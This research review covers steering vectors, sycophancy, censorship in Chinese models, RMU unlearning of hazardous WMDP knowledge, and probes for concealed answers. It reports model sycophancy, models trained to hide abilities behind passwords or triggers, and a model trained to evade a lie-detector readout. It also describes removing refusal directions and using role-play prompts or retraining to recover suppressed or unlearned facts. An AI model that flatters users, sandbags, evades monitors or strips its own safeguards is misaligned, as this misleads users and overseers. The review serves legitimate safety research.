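Vectors that weren't built from examples of sycophancy can still reduce it. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used existing vectors for general roles, each computed as a model's mean activation in the role minus its mean activation as the default assistant. On questions about philosophical opinions, the Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate vectors together achieved 68% of the effect of a purpose-built sycophancy vector in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. Some of the effect in Qwen was probably not specific to these roles, since random vectors of the same length averaged about 40% of the roles' effect.

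To test whether the vectors also made Qwen reject true statements, the team gave it eight true and eight false factual claims. With the Skeptic or Judge vector, it stated the correct fact in all 16 cases. For example, when a user called water a chemical element, the Skeptic version politely corrected the claim, stating that water is a compound. The Devil's Advocate version gave a clear correct answer in 13 cases and left the other three unresolved.

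The role vectors' perfect score is weak evidence that they are safer than a sycophancy vector, because the sycophancy vector and the unsteered model also scored 16 out of 16. Since the unsteered model made no errors, the test could detect damage but not the return of a lost fact. With only 16 claims, a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 17%. If steering made the model deny 14% of true statements, as in Buchan's matched comparison, the model would still get all eight true claims right about 30% of the time. A single AI grader judged the replies knowing which vector had produced each one, and it credited some that stated the right fact but misleadingly agreed with the user.

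### Sycophancy as updating on the prompt

Sycophancy may be hard to remove without also weakening a model's useful ability to take in new information from the prompt. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, a model that defers to a mistaken user is treating the user's claim like any other new information in the prompt, but giving it too much weight.

In the main experiment, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models received questions they had already answered correctly, along with a claim supporting a wrong option. In one version, the claim came from an independent source described as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models adopted the source's answer more often as its stated accuracy rose.

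Some such change is what a rational reader would do. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.90 and the source's answer 0.05. The odds in favour of the source's answer are then 1 to 18. If the source is correct with probability p, and picks evenly among the other nine options when it errs, Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by

9p ÷ (1 − p)

The odds become 1 to 8 for a source that is right 20% of the time, 1 to 2 for one that is right 50% of the time, and 4.5 to 1 for one that is right 90% of the time. Only the most accurate source should change the answer. The researchers use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging updates and don't claim that models follow it.

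Two further tests suggest that models don't change their answers mainly to please the user. When a user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. A user's wrong opinion also had about the same effect when the prompt specified that only a private grader would see the reply. The models could evidently interpret this instruction, because they used it correctly in a separate task where it affected their score.

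On this account, a model that rarely changes its answer when a user disagrees may also rarely change it when given good evidence. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the answer came from a reliable source instead, the rates were 27% and 98%. In half of these cases, the model had first answered incorrectly and the user or source supplied the correct answer.

The researchers tested the link inside two smaller models by zeroing 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy. In Llama 3.1 8B, users then changed the model's answers to new questions less often (38% of the time, down from about 57%). A reliable source's correction also had roughly half as much effect on the log-odds of the right answer (2.86, down from 6.14), while the effect of a reliable source's misleading claim fell by a smaller proportion (from 6.49 to 3.88). In Qwen2.5 7B, misleading claims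 lost more of their influence than corrections did.

About a third of these weights were also among the 1,000 that the same method selected for updating on reliable sources, but only about 1% were among those it selected for recalling facts. This fits the idea that giving way suppresses a fact without disturbing the weights that store it.

Steering did worse than removing weights. To help the model keep its correct answers, the researchers built a vector from the difference between prompts with and without a user's wrong suggestion, much as Kumar and Chopra built their user direction. In Llama, the vector reduced how often the model gave way only from 57.4% to 55.0% on questions like those used to select the weights. On ordinary trivia questions with no user opinion, accuracy fell from 62.4% to 21.6%. It fell by only about 3 points in Qwen2.5 7B, so the damage may depend on the layer and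 strength chosen for each model.

Ablating Kumar and Chopra's authority direction could also stop a model from using good evidence, since they fitted the direction to both correct and wrong endorsements. Removing only the user direction looks more promising because it left deference to sources almost unchanged in three models, but those sources were all wrong. To test whether a reliable source can still correct the model, researchers would have to repeat the ablation on questions the model initially gets wrong, with the source supplying the correct answer.

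## Censored topics and the refusal–compliance vector

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers kept a model from stating a fact by adding a vector, a wrong opinion or a false passage. Some released models withhold facts without these additions. Chinese developers train models such as Qwen and DeepSeek to avoid or distort politically sensitive subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, which the models' training text very probably covered.

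Changing the language of a question can be enough to make a model state facts it otherwise withholds. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked GLM-Z1 9B, a Chinese model, 32 sensitive questions in English and got accurate answers to all of them. In Chinese, the model refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship.

Chinese models censor by deflecting questions as well as by refusing outright. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that they deflected, for example by pointing the user to official channels, in 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English.

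### Computing the vector

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, measure refusal as a matter of degree. For each prompt x, they sample five openings of a reply, each 15 tokens long, and calculate

refusal(x) = Σ p(s | x) f(s)

where p(s | x) is the probability of opening s. The value of f(s) depends on stock phrases. It is 1 for a clear refusal ("I cannot"), 0.5 for a partial one ("As an AI"), −1 for clear compliance ("Sure"), −0.5 if nothing matches and 0 if the signals conflict. If a clear refusal has probability 0.6 and clear compliance 0.3, the score is 0.3.

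They use these scores to sort prompts into refused, answered and uncertain groups. The mean activation of the uncertain group, h₀, is the reference point. They subtract it from the activations of the refused prompts and average the results, giving more weight to prompts with stronger refusals. They do the same for the answered prompts, scale both averages to length one, and subtract:

v = v̂_refuse − v̂_comply

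This is the refusal–compliance vector, where compliance means answering. A prompt's projection, (h − h₀) · v̂, shows how far its activation lies towards refusal. To steer, they first remove this projection and then add a chosen amount of the vector:

h′ = h − [(h − h₀) · v̂]v̂ + λkv̂

k is set so that λ = 1 corresponds roughly to full refusal. At λ = 0, every activation is at the level of the uncertain prompts, and the models refused about half the time.

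The researchers tested eight chat models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Yi families. The correlation between projection and refusal score ranged from 0.71 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.95 in Llama 2 7B. On a benchmark of 100 harmful requests, steering with λ = −1 lowered the models' average refusal probabilities from 0.66–0.97 to 0.02–0.16. On ordinary instructions, λ = 1 raised them from at most 0.03 to 0.47–1.00. At that strength, Llama 2 refused a request for a haiku on the grounds that it could not promote violence. At λ = 0.8, its response began with a refusal but then included a haiku.

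The correlations are somewhat inflated. The prompts mixed harmful and harmless requests, so a vector that only detected harm would also score well, and the researchers chose the layer using the same prompts. The tests also did not cover censored history.

### Thought suppression

Cyberey and Evans studied political topics in three reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. DeepSeek made these models by training versions of Qwen2.5 on the output of its larger R1 model. On sensitive prompts, they often closed the reasoning section immediately, leaving it blank, which the researchers call thought suppression. The table gives percentages of prompts from the study, and its last column is calculated from the other columns.

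| Model size | Skipped reasoning, harmless | Skipped reasoning, harmful | Skipped reasoning, sensitive | Refused, sensitive | Skipped reasoning but did not refuse, sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 3.0 | 2.0 | 59.8 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| 7B | 2.4 | 5.1 | 75.3 | 32.4 | 43.8 |
| 32B | 1.6 | 2.9 | 74.8 | 43.6 | 33.2 |

The models skipped their reasoning in at least 95% of the cases where they refused a sensitive prompt. But they also skipped it on many prompts they answered, and these answers often repeated the Chinese government's position. When asked what would follow from an invasion of Taiwan, the 32B model replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

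When a model is about to skip its reasoning, the first token of the reasoning section is a blank line instead of the usual single line break. The researchers subtracted the probability of the single line break from that of the blank line, and used this score in place of the refusal score to compute a second vector.

Subtracting this vector made the 7B model reason about topics it had refused to discuss. Without steering, it declined to answer when asked what happened in China on June 4, 1989. With λ = −1.6, it described pro-democracy demonstrations led by students and workers, and a government response that included tanks. The question contained none of these details, so the model had evidently stored them.

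The same reply also contained errors. It dated the start of the protests to June 4, when they had begun in April, and it mentioned rubber bullets but not the live ammunition that soldiers fired. In another steered reply, the model's reasoning included the false claim that Taiwan gained international recognition as an independent nation in 1971, the year the United Nations gave China's seat to the government in Beijing. The false details are as fluent as the true ones, so a reader can't tell which facts the model had stored without checking them elsewhere.

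Restoring the model's reasoning doesn't always make it answer. When a user asked for code words to criticise Xi Jinping without alerting censors, the model reasoned at λ = −1.5 and then refused. Thought suppression and refusal are therefore at least partly separate. DeepSeek recommends starting the reply with a line break to make the model reason. Testing the line break without the vector would show whether the vector does anything beyond restoring the reasoning.

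### Checking answers against known facts

Researchers often test methods for uncovering hidden knowledge on models they have built for the purpose. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), for instance, introduced three families of models trained to keep secrets. Researchers know what each of these models is hiding, but the models may not resemble ones that withhold facts for other reasons. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 VL 8B instead of purpose-built models.

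The final test used 90 of the 100 questions that the larger model answered least accurately, out of 960 generated on 12 censored topics. Refusals received a middling accuracy score, so this selection favoured questions the model answered falsely over those it refused. The resulting rates therefore don't describe censored questions in general.

The team built a reference list of facts by sampling 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, a model without this censorship. They kept facts that appeared at least three times and that another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged correct. This left more than 1,500 facts. One is that China detained Liu Xiaobo in 2008 for his part in Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform. Gemini then checked ten answers per question from each Qwen model and marked each fact as stated, missing or contradicted.

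Qwen's occasional correct answers are part of the evidence that it had stored the facts. On average, a single answer from the unaided 32B model stated 45% of the reference facts. Over ten answers, the model stated 69% of the facts more often than it contradicted them. For the 8B model, the figures were 14% and 26%.

The team then tried several ways of recovering more facts. The table shows the average percentage of facts stated per answer, the percentage of answers that contradicted at least one fact, and the percentage that were refusals. Each cell gives the 32B model's result first and the 8B model's second.

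| Method | Facts stated | Answers with a falsehood | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 / 14.1 | 36.6 / 45.4 | 6.4 / 17.6 |
| Instruction to be honest or neutral | 57.2 / 17.3 | 35.2 / 36.2 | 4.9 / 35.4 |
| Sixteen earlier questions with true answers | 72.3 / 33.7 | 20.7 / 48.4 | 4.6 / 13.1 |
| Completion without chat formatting | 53.5 / 29.2 | 16.9 / 29.4 | 5.2 / 5.1 |
| Fine-tuning on honest answers | 55.4 / 52.3 | 32.9 / 37.0 | 4.1 / 0.9 |
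| Truthfulness steering vector | 61.8 / 23.0 | 24.8 / 46.4 | 2.2 / 9.7 |
| Refusal direction removed | 61.2 / 24.5 | 23.4 / 57.8 | 0.8 / 0.6 |

Putting 16 answered questions before the sensitive one worked best for the larger model. Random chat exchanges also helped, so much of the gain seems to come more from the long prompt conversation than from the examples of honesty. For the smaller model, fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated topics worked best, raising the share of facts recovered over ten answers from 26% to 73%. The training data didn't contain these facts, so they must have been in the weights already.

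Having a model complete text without chat formatting requires no retraining, so any facts this recovers were suppressed in the sense defined earlier. The researchers wrote a transcript in which a "censored Chinese AI" evades the question, and let the model continue as an "Unbiased AI". Over ten answers, the 8B model recovered 61% of the facts. In DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, the same prompt raised the share of facts stated per answer from 15% to 62% and cut the share of answers containing a falsehood from 38% to 6%.

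This prompt hints that the true answer will be critical of the Chinese government, and a model could guess some of the reference facts from that alone. For example, it could guess that the lack of a transparent investigation into a police incident in Hong Kong deepened public suspicion. It is much less likely to guess the name of Charter 08. Scoring names and dates separately from the other facts would show how much guessing contributes.

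The researchers had the 8B model write the user's next message, hoping it would reveal the facts there. This method had worked on models built to keep secrets, but here the model stated only 8.6% of the facts, fewer than with no method at all.

### Do refusals and falsehoods have the same cause?

The models could often identify their own false answers. When Casademunt and colleagues showed Qwen3 32B its earlier answers as if another model had written them, it flagged 81% of the untruthful ones and 8% of the truthful ones. It may have relied partly on the style of official statements. The 8B model also did well at this task, but when asked directly whether it had just said anything inaccurate, it answered yes after only 21% of its untruthful answers and, oddly, 52% of its truthful ones.

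Removing the refusal direction from the 8B model nearly eliminated refusals but increased the share of all replies that contained a falsehood. The model answered more questions, and the share of non-refusals with a falsehood stayed about the same, at 55% before and 58% after. If refusals and falsehoods had the same cause, removing the direction should have reduced both.

In the 32B model, the same share fell from 39% to 24%, so the direction may contribute to both behaviours there. But the researchers used publicly available versions whose makers had removed the direction from the weights and then lightly fine-tuned the models to repair any damage. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data alone also made the censored models more truthful, so the light fine-tuning might explain some of the improvement.

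García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, treat the two behaviours as one. Their automated judge counts official narratives, changes of subject and omissions as refusals. They also refine the refusal–compliance vector by giving less weight to directions along which activations for answered prompts already vary a lot:

v ∝ (Σ + cI)⁻¹(μ_refuse − μ_comply)

where μ is a group's mean activation, Σ is the covariance of the answered group and c is a small constant. Suppose the means differ by 2 along each of two axes, and the answered prompts have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Ignoring c, the vector's components are 0.5 and 2, so it points mostly along the second axis.

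Subtracting this vector from Qwen3-Next 80B lowered its refusal rate, in this broad sense, from 92% to 24% on 340 political prompts. The model still refused 99% of harmful requests. But in two 4-billion-parameter models, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% or 99% to 78% in one and 55% in the other. The broad refusal rate counts refusals and official narratives together, so it doesn't show how far each declined. García-Ferrero and colleagues did not check whether the new answers were true.

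A vector built from political prompts may represent the topic as well as refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* checked for this problem in its 11 refusal directions. Politics and law appeared in all 11 sets of prompts, so subject matter alone can't explain why the directions differ. Frank, by contrast, subtracted the mean activation for non-sensitive prompts from the mean for politically sensitive ones, whether or not the model refused them.

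Removing that direction from Qwen3 8B stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented history, such as putting Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen. Of 96 replies, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date and only 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that this model's knowledge of the events is entangled with the direction that controls censorship.

Another possible explanation is that the edit damaged the model. Frank subtracted between 2 and 20 times each activation's component along the direction, whereas ordinary ablation subtracts it once. Subtracting it eight times reverses the component and makes it seven times as large. Doing the same with a direction for harmful requests produced no wrong events in 48 replies, so a strong edit doesn't always have this effect. But none of those replies was fully accurate, and about a third were still refusals.

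Frank reports that the same edit restores accurate answers in three other models. The human ratings support this only weakly, because accurate replies rose from 15 to 17 out of 32.

Attention seems to help start a refusal. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, found an attention head in Qwen3 8B, L17H17, that attends to the sensitive word in a political prompt but to punctuation in a matched harmless one. When this head was switched off, five of the six later heads tested contributed less to refusal. The head's own effect was small. Replacing its output on sensitive prompts with its output on harmless ones closed only 1.1% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt on the study's internal measure of refusal.

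This circuit can't account for most of the model's censorship, because the model seldom refuses. Across 120 political prompts, it refused nine, including all eight about Tiananmen. Newer versions of Qwen may refuse even less. When Frank put 16 sensitive questions to Qwen3.5 4B in Chinese, it refused none, and an automated judge gave its answers the highest possible score for repeating the official narrative, though the judge tended to overcount such framing. The absence of refusals is a problem for Cyberey and Evans's method, which can't compute a vector without prompts that the model refuses.

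## Unlearned facts: deleted, or still in the weights

Training a model to refuse or deflect leaves facts in its weights, as the censored Qwen models showed. Unlearning is training meant to remove the facts themselves. Developers might want to remove private data, copyrighted books or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a widely used unlearning method, is closely related to steering. It trains a model's weights to push the activations towards a fixed vector whenever a chosen topic comes up. Unlike ordinary steering, which leaves the weights unchanged and so can't erase a fact, RMU could in principle erase facts.

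### How RMU works

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with a test of hazardous knowledge with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The first version of the method used an ordinary steering vector. They ran the model on "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at", each followed by the same hazardous subject, and subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones. They then trained the model to shift its activations by this vector on hazardous text.

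In April 2024 the team switched to a simpler method that performed about as well, according to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a software index. The simpler method, RMU, uses a random vector, so the direction from expert to novice was apparently not essential.

RMU needs two collections of text, a forget set on the hazardous topic and a retain set of ordinary writing. The developer draws a random vector u, scales it to length one and keeps it fixed throughout training. Training then adjusts a few early layers to minimise

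L = (mean of ‖h − cu‖² over the forget set) + α × (mean of ‖h − h₀‖² over the retain set)

where h is the activation at one chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's activation for the same token, c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term pulls the activation of every hazardous token towards the same point, cu. The second term keeps activations on ordinary text where they were.

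Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 100, so the target is (60, 80). If the activations of two hazardous tokens are (2, 1) and (−1, 3), training has to move them by (58, 79) and (61, 77). These moves are nearly identical and almost parallel to u, so training adjusts the weights to add roughly the same long vector to every hazardous token's activation.

Adding a steering vector would preserve the difference between the two tokens' activations, which is (3, −2). Perfect RMU training would remove that difference by moving both activations to (60, 80), but real training doesn't move them all the way there.

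RMU's effect depends heavily on keywords. According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt, RMU distorts the activations of all the tokens that follow.

The first version lowered the accuracy of Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%. Its overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, though its scores on virology and computer security dropped steeply. Linear probes on the unlearned model did little better than chance. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the method had done more than hide the knowledge, but a failed probe is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone from the weights.

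In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) showed mathematically that such a push produces wrong or nonsensical answers because it reduces the model's confidence in the tokens it generates. They also found that RMU works less well in middle and later layers. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, makes the target's length proportional to that of the original activation, and it works in most layers.

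Unlearned models don't usually refuse when they fail to state a fact. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* looked for a refusal direction in models trained with six unlearning methods and found a clean one for only one method. Ablating that direction cut refusals from 98% to zero. A compliance direction, meaning one that controls whether a model answers or refuses, is therefore unlikely to explain why models trained with the other five methods don't state the facts.

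### Taking the vector out again

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024), an informal note based on a few days' work, compares Zephyr with a version unlearned using RMU. On hazardous prompts, the two models' activations diverged sharply at layer 8, where RMU's target applies, and the unlearned model's activations suddenly became much larger in norm. Arditi and Chughtai call the vector that RMU adds "junk". They estimated its direction separately for biology and cybersecurity, then ablated both directions.

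The unlearned model had answered a question about processor instructions with disconnected words and blank lines. With the junk removed, it gave a coherent explanation. On a question about drug resistance in influenza it also became fluent, but its answer contradicted the original model's. Coherence alone is therefore not evidence that the knowledge has returned, so they also measured accuracy on the benchmark:

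share recovered = (accuracy after ablation − unlearned accuracy) ÷ (original accuracy − unlearned accuracy)

The share of lost accuracy that was recovered was about 71% for biology and 45% for cybersecurity. For example, if unlearning had lowered a model's accuracy from 65% to 30%, recovering 71% of the loss would bring it back to about 55%.

The recovered answers came back without retraining, so they were suppressed in the sense defined earlier. Two averaged directions could hardly have supplied the answers to hundreds of different questions.

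Arditi and Chughtai suggest an explanation for why ablation recovered only part of the knowledge. RMU, as implemented, changes only what MLP neurons write to the residual stream, not what activates them. Neurons that used to contribute useful information on hazardous topics now write junk. Ablation removes the junk but can't restore the earlier contribution. Their preliminary checks were inconclusive.

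In reply to the note, one of the benchmark's creators said it was unclear whether RMU should still count as unlearning or as a robust form of refusal. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), lists RMU among methods meant to suppress knowledge, and gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted text less likely, among methods meant to remove it. These groups reflect what the designers intended, so a method listed under removal may still only suppress knowledge.

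### Retraining on unrelated facts

Deeb and Roger tested both types of method in Llama 3 8B. As described earlier, they retrained each unlearned model on some of the removed facts and tested it on the others. Besides RMU, they tried gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the unwanted facts with ordinary training on other text, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. They measured

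recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after retraining) ÷ (original model's accuracy after the same retraining)

with both accuracies taken on the facts left out of retraining. The original model gets the same retraining because practice with multiple-choice questions could itself improve its score.

For facts from initial training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Accuracy on the "removed" facts was still high after retraining even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25%.

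Retraining can change a general tendency to withhold facts of this type. It could not have taught the model the missing answers, because the facts used in retraining gave no clue to the facts in the test.

Deeb and Roger checked this reasoning with randomly generated names and birth years. They took a model that had never seen any of them, trained it on some, and tested it on the rest. It scored at most 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing.

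Other relearning experiments are harder to interpret. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) reversed unlearning with small amounts of loosely related text, but that text may contain part of the answer. In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues warn that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model, which can make unlearning look shallower than it is. Testing on facts independent of the retraining text is the best available protection against this.

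The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing, however. If the original model scores 80% after retraining, a model that knows nothing and scores 25% by guessing would still have a recovery rate of 25 ÷ 80, or 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 70%, and the model's margin above chance would be a little over four fifths of the original's.

Unlearning seemed to work in one case, when Deeb and Roger first taught the model random birth years and then tried to remove them. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the rates for the other two methods were below 35%. If the original model scored close to 100%, a model that had never learned the birth years would have a rate of about 31%, so those two methods may have erased most of these facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a brief round of extra training are more superficial and easier to remove, so success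 on them may not carry over to facts from initial training.

They also tested whether retraining can recover facts that were suppressed individually. They taught the model birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of them by training only the second half. The first half's weights no longer changed, so the facts had to remain there. Accuracy fell to 35% on the suppressed birth years but stayed at 82% on the others. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the suppressed ones back to 83%.

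So the test can detect facts that are certainly present. It could still miss them if each fact were hidden in a different part of the network, because uncovering one would not help uncover the next.

### Erasing a concept from its words

Several later methods keep RMU's approach but change the vector. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) includes a variant that uses the original activation plus a random vector as its target, so the trained weights reproduce the effect of a steering vector exactly. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing all features alike and proposes a more selective change. According to *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), misdirection can also produce side behaviours and capabilities that developers can control.

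In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) instead change the token embeddings, which earlier methods leave alone. A token's embedding is the vector the model looks up for it before the first layer, and it already carries some knowledge. The embeddings of "Hogwarts" and "wand", for example, may share a component related to Harry Potter. If unlearning changes only the MLPs, that component remains and may make the concept easier to relearn.

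Their method, EMBER, writes each embedding as a sum of shared directions, most of which apply to only a few tokens. It picks out the directions that belong mainly to the unwanted concept and subtracts them:

e′ = e − δ(y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + …)

where e is a token's embedding, each z is a direction tied to the concept, each y is the amount of that direction in the embedding, and δ sets the strength. The edit changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary per concept. After erasing Harry Potter, Gemma 2 2B could still describe Prince Harry, but it asked for more context when asked who the main character in Harry Potter is.

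The researchers added EMBER to RMU and to CRISP, which trains a model to suppress SAE latents linked to the concept. They also added it to their own method, which removes concept directions from MLP weights. The table gives average multiple-choice accuracy on 18 concepts, after erasure and after retraining on a small set of paragraphs about the erased concept. Before erasure, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.4% and Gemma 73.3%.

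| Method | Llama, erased | Llama, retrained | Gemma, erased | Gemma, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8 | 70 | 43.4 | 56 |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2 | 47 | 29.9 | 47 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76 | 32.9 | 55 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9 | 52 | 29.2 | 42 |
| MLP directions with EMBER | 29.1 | 35 | 37.7 | about 44 |

In Llama, EMBER roughly halved the accuracy that the RMU-unlearned model regained after retraining. In Gemma, the final score was lower with EMBER only because the starting score was lower. Retraining restored about 17 points with EMBER and 13 without it.

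Editing the right tokens was not enough by itself. When the researchers added random noise to the same embeddings and changed nothing else, Llama still scored 76.9%, compared with 45.8% with EMBER alone.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Deeb and Roger's, because paragraphs about a concept can teach a model some of the answers. That makes the 35% more impressive, since it includes whatever the model learned from the paragraphs. But it doesn't prove that the facts are gone. A model looks up facts from its representation of a name, so damaging the name's embedding may leave the facts stored in the MLPs but keep the model from retrieving them. Suslik and colleagues also note that they edited only English tokens, which would not suppress a concept when the prompt refers to it in another language.

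### A lie detector for hidden answers

In September 2026, Dingeto reported a way to check whether a model recognises an answer it doesn't give. The method copies a police technique in which an examiner reads a suspect several details of a crime, one of them true, and looks for a stronger bodily reaction to the true one.

The model sees a question with its answer options, and the researcher records the activation x at the last token of each option. On questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, the researcher computes

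w = mean of (x for the correct option − average x for the wrong options)

For a new question, each option's score is x · w, and the highest score indicates the answer the model recognises. Ten known questions were enough to find a useful direction in Gemma 2 9B.

Dingeto told eight models to contradict their stored knowledge. The readout still found the correct option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models couldn't answer. In models trained to hide their abilities, it found 85% of the concealed answers in one that answered wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger, and 93% in one that other researchers had locked with a password.

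The questions had more than two options, so the readout could not find the truth just by detecting which answer the model was about to give and choosing the other. Adding the direction w to the tokens of a wrong option made Gemma choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. This shows that w can influence answers, though Dingeto did not establish that the model needs it.

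After unlearning with RMU, by contrast, the readout's accuracy in Gemma fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions Gemma had never been able to answer. In a version that unlearned only cybersecurity, accuracy on that subject fell to 34%. Accuracy also fell in biology, from 91% to 68%, and in chemistry, from 76% to 51%, but the readout still worked in both subjects. Dingeto therefore classes RMU as erasure.

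RMU's loss helps explain this result. If the two activations from the earlier example, (2, 1) and (−1, 3), represent two answer options and the readout vector is w = (1, 2), their scores are 4 and 5. Adding (60, 80) to both activations raises the scores to 224 and 225, so the second option still scores higher. Replacing both activations with (60, 80) gives each option a score of 220, so the readout can no longer distinguish them.

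Adding an ordinary steering vector to every option would not change their order at that layer. RMU is different because it trains the model to represent the options similarly. In practice, the readout uses later layers, but those layers receive the distorted activations.

A low score can also be misleading if the model was trained to evade the readout. Dingeto trained a model this way, and its score fell to the level of unknown questions, even though the model could still answer 71% of the low-scoring questions when given its trigger.

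### One unlearned model, three verdicts

Dingeto's conclusion about RMU differs from Deeb and Roger's only because they use the different criteria described earlier. Dingeto tests what can be recovered without retraining, while Deeb and Roger test what the weights still contain, so RMU can pass the first test and fail the second.

All three research groups examined an RMU version of Zephyr. In Dingeto's readout, accuracy on biology fell from 91% to 46%. Arditi and Chughtai recovered about 71% of the lost biology score by changing the activations. Deeb and Roger recovered most of the lost accuracy by retraining.

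Ablation falls between the other two tests because it leaves the weights unchanged but can't be done by someone who can only send prompts. The biology answers that Arditi and Chughtai recovered count as erased under Dingeto's criterion but as suppressed under the definition used here.

Results from prompt-based tests of RMU mostly agree with Dingeto's. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* tested eight unlearning methods on three model families. RMU held up, while another method, ELM, regained as much as 57.3% accuracy when the prompt changed. Each method therefore has to be tested separately to establish that prompts can't recover the unlearned knowledge.

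### Invented authors as a baseline for ignorance

Any test for missing knowledge needs an example of real ignorance for comparison. *The Geometry of Ignorance*, published in November 2026, uses questions about authors whom other researchers invented for a benchmark. No model can have learned about these people from its training text, and none of the ten models tested answered any of the questions correctly.

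The test compares each question with a version that replaces the identifying name. Subtracting the altered question's activations from the original's cancels much of the effect of the shared wording and leaves a vector for what the name contributes. Across many questions, these vectors should point in similar directions if the model has stored facts about the subject and scatter if it hasn't.

One measure splits the questions into ten batches, averages the vectors in each, scales the averages to length one, and computes

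scatter = mean squared distance between pairs of averages = 2 − 2c

where c is their mean cosine. The scatter is 0 if all the averages point the same way and 2 if they are perpendicular. It was higher for the invented authors than for Harry Potter in all ten models, by 1.2 on average, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.6 in the mean cosine.

Some of this difference may come from how varied the questions are rather than from what the model knows. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while the other set covers different people, whose names might produce scattered vectors even if the model knew about these authors. Questions about equally varied real authors would be a better comparison.

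The researchers then applied five unlearning methods to three models. After gradient ascent, Llama 3 8B's answers had no overlap with the correct ones, but the scatter had barely changed. RMU changed the geometry more noticeably, but the pattern for a known subject remained. This fits the other evidence that RMU disrupts activations more deeply than methods that act on the output.

Across 44 to 45 unlearned models, those with more scattered vectors tended to recover less of the unlearned information when given examples in the prompt (a correlation of −0.51). But models that scored higher on a related measure of dispersion tended to recover more through steering (+0.48). A developer therefore can't use either score alone to predict every type of recovery.

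### A network small enough to trace

In a large model, no one can list everything the weights contain. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, avoided this problem with a tiny network that compresses 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They trained it to stop reporting one feature, B, while continuing to report the other 15. Each output is

output = max(0, s + b)

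where s is a score computed from the four numbers and b is a constant called the bias. If B's score is 0.4 and training lowers its bias to −0.5, the output is 0. Restoring the bias to −0.1 gives 0.3, so the network reports B again.

The researchers first kept the compression step fixed and tested 100 networks in which B shared an axis with another feature, A, which pointed the opposite way. After suppression, B's output could not be used to distinguish inputs with B from inputs without it any better than chance (0.505, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Restoring the one bias raised the score to 0.815.

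A different repair also raised B's output, but it responded more to A than to B, and the same measure fell to 0.159. So when an unlearned model starts giving answers again, researchers need to check that the answers are right, as Arditi and Chughtai did.

When training could also change the compression step, restoring the bias no longer helped (0.501). A linear probe on the four numbers also scored near chance (0.511). But a more flexible probe still scored 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression, so some information about B remained. Adding a little noise to the four numbers lowered that probe's score to near chance too (0.502).

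B's signal could fade even when training didn't target it. In one experiment, the researchers trained only the other 15 outputs, and B's contribution to the four numbers shrank from 0.2 to 0.0025. B was unrelated to the other features, so it added noise to their reconstruction, and training reduced that noise. When the researchers set B to zero in the inputs during this training, its contribution stayed at 0.2.

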